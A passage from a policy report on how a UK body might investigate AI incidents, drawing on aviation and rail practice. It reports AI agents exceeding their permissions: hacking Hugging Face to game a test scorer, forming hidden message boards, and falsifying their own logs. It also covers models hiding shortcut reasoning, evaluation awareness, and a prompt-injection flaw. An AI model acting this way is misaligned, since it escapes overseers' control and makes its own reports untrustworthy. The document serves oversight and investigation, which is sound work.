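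The table applies two laws, a bill and a policy proposal to these events. California's *SB 53* requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". In the Act, that term means certain harms that have happened, whereas in aviation it means near-accidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require reports within 72 hours. The last row is GovAI's near-miss proposal.

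| Rule | What triggers a report | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Epoch AI website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | No, according to state officials; the deception trigger is arguable | No | Probably not |
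| EU AI Act (in force) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unauthorised access to model weights; deception of the developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it; loss of control; or a further trigger that requires harm | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
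| GovAI (proposal) | Near misses as well as harm, including events in training, evaluation and internal use | Yes | Probably | Probably |

Most of these classifications are interpretations, and a regulator or court might disagree with them. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

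A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. But the lawyer would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

California's legislators chose this high bar. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* contrasted this with New York's bill, which then also covered potential harm. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that New York's final law and a similar law in Illinois use essentially California's definition. They conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the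 American bar.

The attack on Hugging Face was too minor to require a report in California, but it is less clear whether EU law required one. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack caused none of the harms the AI Act lists, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, and the EU's AI Office found its disclosure insufficient and began looking into the case.

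The FRONTIER Act would probably settle the first case, since its loss-of-control trigger requires no injury. It is less clear whether a model has escaped control if it only fills in the wrong form and its developer could have stopped it at any time but wasn't watching.

The Epoch case also raises the question of who should report. These laws place the duty on the developer, but Trajectory Labs was running the test and Epoch owned the website. Aviation spreads the duty much more widely. The AAIB's *Report an aircraft accident or serious incident* lists those who must report as the crew, owner and operator, the people who designed or maintained the aircraft, air traffic controllers, aerodrome staff and the regulator's employees. A UK law for AI could include outside testers and the organisations whose systems an agent enters. The investigator might then hear about events that the developer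 had missed or chosen not to report.

Of the four, GovAI's approach fits the transport model best because it covers events that exposed a weakness without hurting anyone. Its drawback is the volume of reports. UK AISI (2026) examined 122 test runs and found that agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them, about 8%. That rate may not hold elsewhere, but even at a small fraction of it, a developer that runs agents all day could generate a great many reports.

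### Choosing among the reports

The AAIB already receives far more reports than it could investigate in depth. In 2025 it had 783 notifications, which the AAIB handled as follows:

| Outcome | Number | Share of notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Formal investigation | 1 | 0.1% |
| Field investigation | 23 | 2.9% |
| Investigation by correspondence | 56 | 7.2% |
| Record-only investigation | 131 | 16.7% |
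| None of these | 572 | 73.1% |

Only about one in ten notifications led to more than a record-only investigation, and about one in thirty-three led to a field or formal investigation. The AAIB still advises people to report an event if they are unsure whether it qualifies, because early information is often poor and inspectors would rather decide for themselves.

The harm an event caused does not reliably predict whether investigating it will be useful. Between mid-2003 and mid-2023 the AAIB carried out field investigations into 126 accidents and 279 incidents and serious incidents involving commercial or emergency-service aircraft. About 52% of the accident investigations produced safety recommendations, compared with 42% of the others. Because there were more incidents and serious incidents, they accounted for 116 of the 181 investigations that produced recommendations.

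The AAIB gives practical reasons for investigating near-accidents. The aircraft is usually intact, the crew can explain what they did, and there is less public pressure or worry about liability. Inspectors can also find out which safeguard stopped the event from getting worse. Most of this should apply to AI, although the lawsuits over Hugging Face suggest that an AI event can cause worry about liability even when nobody is injured.

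An AI body could therefore have a duty to investigate a short list of grave events, such as deaths or major disruption to essential services, and discretion over everything else. The air regulation says the scope of an investigation should depend on the lessons it can offer and on the cost-efficient use of resources, and an AI body could use the same test. The visa applications might then deserve a short inquiry by correspondence. The harm was trivial, but other developers also build practice versions of real websites and would benefit from knowing why this one failed to contain the model.

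Severity scales can help with a first sort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three incidents from the summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. An investigator with staff for only one would still have to choose among them on other grounds.

Grouping related events would save more effort. The 10 runs that UK AISI flagged contained 19 cases of agents exceeding their limits, but the institute found these were "not separate incidents". Most came from one burst of activity by a single agent over four days in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) likewise sorted its examples into four kinds of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data.

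However, grouping events by appearance can hide their different causes. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, warns against treating that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI as four instances of the same kind of escape. The causes included failures of containment, configuration and authorisation. A single inquiry into "AI escapes" might have recommended stronger containment to a company whose problem was a badly configured test.

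Treating the 20 visa applications as one event is reasonable, but it can hide the importance of the single application in May. That application may be the most instructive, because catching it could have prevented the 19 in August. An investigator would do best to group reports provisionally by suspected cause, and to separate them if the evidence pointed to different failures.

This much discretion would also let an investigator avoid cases that might embarrass ministers or an important company. Publishing a line or two about each serious report it declined to pursue, including the reason, would make this harder to hide.

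## Getting the evidence after an AI incident

Nearly all the evidence an investigator needs after an AI incident is data on somebody's computers. Rail inspectors have already investigated a failure of this kind.

### The Cambrian Coast signalling failure

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Gwynedd, Wales, without the temporary speed limits that the signalling system should have sent them. Since 2011 the line had used a pilot version of a European system that replaces lineside signals and shows the permitted speed in the driver's cab. According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h. The limit there was 30 km/h, intended to give people on the crossing enough warning. No accident resulted.

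A driver discovered the fault. RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), describes him telling the signaller that the speed on his display did not account for the temporary limits. The fault began the previous evening, when a signalling computer restarted automatically without uploading those limits. Network Rail's summary of the investigation, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, adds that a display screen had wrongly shown the limits as loaded and ready to send.

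Anyone who relied on that screen would have concluded that the trains had their speed limits, and the signallers had no working way to check what the system was sending. The RAIB could still establish when the data went missing, which trains ran without it and how the screen misled people, but its investigation started because an alert driver noticed the problem.

The RAIB made five recommendations. One asked Network Rail to specify the safety documents it expects from suppliers, including what the RAIB called "the traceability of safety evidence throughout the project's life cycle". A software fault may result from a design decision made years earlier, and inspectors can trace it only if someone kept the records. A year after the report, the rail regulator, ORR (2020), said one recommendation was in place and work on the other four was continuing.

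### What an AI agent leaves behind

An airliner's recorders store its speed, height, control positions and cockpit sound. Regulations specify what they must record, and manufacturers build them to survive a crash. British law does not require an equivalent recorder for a frontier AI developer's agents.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The activity log should contain the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, any web pages or files the model read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps. The investigator also needs the exact model version and its settings, and details of the agent's tools and permissions. The developer, the business that deployed the agent and the companies that run the tools may each hold some of these records.

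Public accounts of AI incidents usually leave out most of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The published advisories didn't show whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs.

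The log of an agent's actions is better evidence than the result of its task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, points out that a test score can hide dangerous actions the agent took along the way. An investigator would also want records of the developer's own monitoring, to learn which alarms went off, if any, and who saw them. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

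Investigators can learn less from even a complete log of a model's prompts and outputs than from a flight recorder. Engineers understand aircraft well enough to work out from the control positions why one turned, but they can't work out from prompts and outputs why a model responded as it did. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it. Investigators of a case like that would need the training records, because logs of individual conversations would mostly show the symptoms.

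### Running the event again

An AI investigator can rerun an incident with one thing changed, which air investigators can only approximate in a simulator. Reruns might help explain the Hugging Face break-in, for example. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 30–40% of the target programs in OpenAI's hacking test were impossible to break into in the intended way. METR thinks these impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. Investigators could test this by giving the same model only solvable tasks.

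METR couldn't do that with the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it left investigators without the most important evidence. Companies also withdraw or update models for commercial reasons, so a rerun a few months later may involve a different system under the same name.

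Even with the right model, the results will vary, because models choose their words partly at random. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the random seed (the number that fixes those choices) and the temperature setting, which controls how random they are. But a seed does not restore the websites an agent visited or the other agents it dealt with. Without an exact copy of the conditions, an investigator has to rerun the event many times. If an agent misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a hundred reruns will miss it about 90% of the time.

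The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, much as the agents in the Epoch AI incident recognised the copied website. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so developers take the possibility seriously. Reproducing the bad behaviour in a rerun is therefore strong evidence that the suspected conditions can cause it, but failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that they can't.

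### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, as if a pilot had narrated every decision to the cockpit recorder. This text looks like the best evidence of all. By reading it, researchers have caught models planning to cheat, and METR relied on such text to explain why agents joined the attack. The agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning.

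Training can make a model's written reasoning much less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to figures from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

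Over the same run, shortcut-related language fell by 61% while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have concluded the model was improving. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

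An AI model may do some of its reasoning without putting it into words. OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written steps, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

Confidentiality helps human witnesses to speak freely, but it does not make a model's written reasoning more reliable. That reliability depends largely on how the developer trained the model. Investigators should treat the reasoning as a source of leads, check it against what the agent did, and ask for the training records that show whether the developer had ever penalised the model's reasoning.

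### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in is the nearest thing so far to an independent accident investigation of a frontier developer. OpenAI invited METR in, and two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August 2026. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

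The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test calculated its scores rather than stealing answers. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious trials, and could not rule out subtler cases.

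OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. These topics make up most of what an accident investigator would want to say about the organisation. METR also did not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

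METR's evidence was also incomplete. It worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions over the system that held the messages, but METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board.

Three people could not read that much material in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that took some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A permanent investigator could reduce that risk by using a model from another developer, but that would expose one company's secrets to a competitor's system. Running an open model on the investigator's own computers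 would avoid this, though the model might be less capable.

A UK branch needs no invitation, sets its own scope and can go directly to the evidence, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for each dataset. OpenAI picked the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and METR significantly revised its report. A branch inspector could have demanded the larger set on the first day. METR said the nine OpenAI researchers it spoke to were forthcoming, but it had no power to summon anyone who preferred not to talk.

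OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, whereas a British branch's inspectors have the final say over their own report. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it was aware that its choices might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

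Readers on the forum LessWrong, which carries the report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, were more critical. One said that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. This is a reasonable complaint about the arrangement, though unfair to METR, which set out the inquiry's limitations at length. No British law would have required OpenAI to give METR as much as it did, and OpenAI could have given nothing.

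### When the evidence is abroad

Even if Parliament gave a UK AI investigator all the AAIB's powers, most of the evidence would still be in California or China. Annex 13 deals with this problem for aircraft. The state where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each appoint an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest lines of questioning. Other states must supply relevant information when the investigating state asks for it. If a Boeing crashes in Britain, the AAIB leads and American investigators take part, usually with advisers from Boeing.

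AI has no comparable treaty, though some of the roles would transfer easily. The developer's home country would be the state of design, and the country of the business using the agent would be the state of the operator. The place of the accident is harder to determine, because an agent might run in an Irish data centre, on instructions from a British company, and damage systems in five other countries. A treaty would need a rule for choosing the lead investigator, and each participating country would need its own investigation body.

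Existing co-operation is much looser. Ezell and colleagues cite the UK and US AI institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model as one way to give investigators access. That testing was voluntary and took place before release, and a company facing lawsuits over an incident might be less willing to co-operate.

The UK could still obtain some evidence on its own. It could compel British hospitals, banks and other businesses to hand over their records of what an agent did. It could search a developer's UK offices, which would be most useful with Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. It could also make access to the British market conditional on producing records held abroad. That condition would be awkward to enforce, since doing so would cut off British customers who had done nothing wrong.

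A British investigator would struggle to compel an American developer that refused to hand over evidence. The UK–US Data Access Agreement lets British authorities obtain data directly from American communications providers, but only to deal with serious crime, so a no-blame investigator could not use it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An accident investigator might not count as such a body, but few companies would want to rely on that.

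Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A British investigator could run these models without anyone's permission, but would still lack the training records and the original logs.

### Secrets, privacy and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to guard this material. Training methods are valuable, and OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations of its models' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. Users' prompts can contain medical or financial details. Logs of a successful attack may show other people how to carry out a similar one.

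Most of these concerns justify restricting what investigators publish rather than what they see. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, that investigators be able to ask for fuller ones, and that a severe case can justify access to the model itself. Investigators could examine the model on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. Rules on protected evidence, like those the branches already have, could cover prompts and trade secrets as well as witness statements.

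An investigator that collected everything would become a tempting target for hackers and foreign governments. It could avoid this by inspecting the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, but the developer would then control the computers and search tools. The investigator should at least be able to run its own searches and take away a sealed copy of the logs it relies on, so that nobody can change them later.

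### Rules for keeping the evidence

A right to see records is little use if the company has already deleted them. The marine rules require a ship's master to preserve evidence after an accident, which works because the master knows there has been one. An AI developer may not know that an incident has happened, as Anthropic's late discovery of the false tip to Philadelphia police showed. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping users' prompts and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Logs from internal tests may follow other rules, but if a similar event had happened in ordinary use and been discovered as late, the record would already have been deleted under the 30-day default.

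They propose a standard initial retention period that a developer extends if an investigation becomes necessary, with longer retention for riskier work, such as agents that can spend a user's money. This is a sensible compromise, although the initial period should reflect how long companies take to notice problems. They also accept that a full investigation may be impossible for some approved customers, whose agreements mean the developer stores nothing. For agents that can act on outside systems, a regulator could require at least a record of the actions, even if the prompts stay private.

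The idea of compulsory recording predates today's AI agents. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" to continuously record their sensor readings and internal state. A box suits a robot because its relevant history happens mostly in one machine, but an AI agent may be one of thousands running in a data centre, so the recorder has to be part of the service. It also has to be out of the agents' reach, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed.

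GovAI wants governments to specify what data frontier developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways to tell which agent was responsible for an action (agent attribution). A common list would help because companies would otherwise decide for themselves what to keep. Attribution would let a victim or an investigator connect a strange login in one country to a developer in another. It would probably work best for agents that stay within their permitted tools. OpenAI's agents reached the internet partly through a computer rented by another company's customer, and an outsider could easily have mistaken that computer for the source.

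METR has also asked companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A UK law could go further by letting an investigator order a developer to preserve a model that the developer intends to withdraw. The developer could still shut off access to the model, as long as inspectors could later run it under secure conditions.

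The checklist below combines these proposals with the gaps in the cases above.

| What to preserve | Who is likely to hold it | What its loss would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, standing instructions and outside material the model read | Developer; business using the agent | Telling whether a user, an attacker or the developer prompted the behaviour |
| Actions and tool use, with exact times | Developer; tool providers; affected organisations | Reconstructing the sequence and detecting falsified logs |
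| Messages between agents | Developer; any outside service the agents used | Seeing whether agents worked together |
| Written reasoning, and whether training penalised it | Developer | Finding leads on motive and judging how far to trust them |
| The exact model, its settings, random seeds and connecting software | Developer | Rerunning the event |
| Training records and a log of changes | Developer | Tracing the behaviour to a particular update or training method |
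| Monitoring alerts and how staff responded | Developer; sometimes the business using the agent | Explaining why nobody stopped the event sooner |
| Earlier test results and approval decisions | Developer; outside testers; AISI | Finding out whether anyone missed a warning |
| Agent identifiers and account records | Developer; cloud and tool providers | Linking the event to a model and a company |
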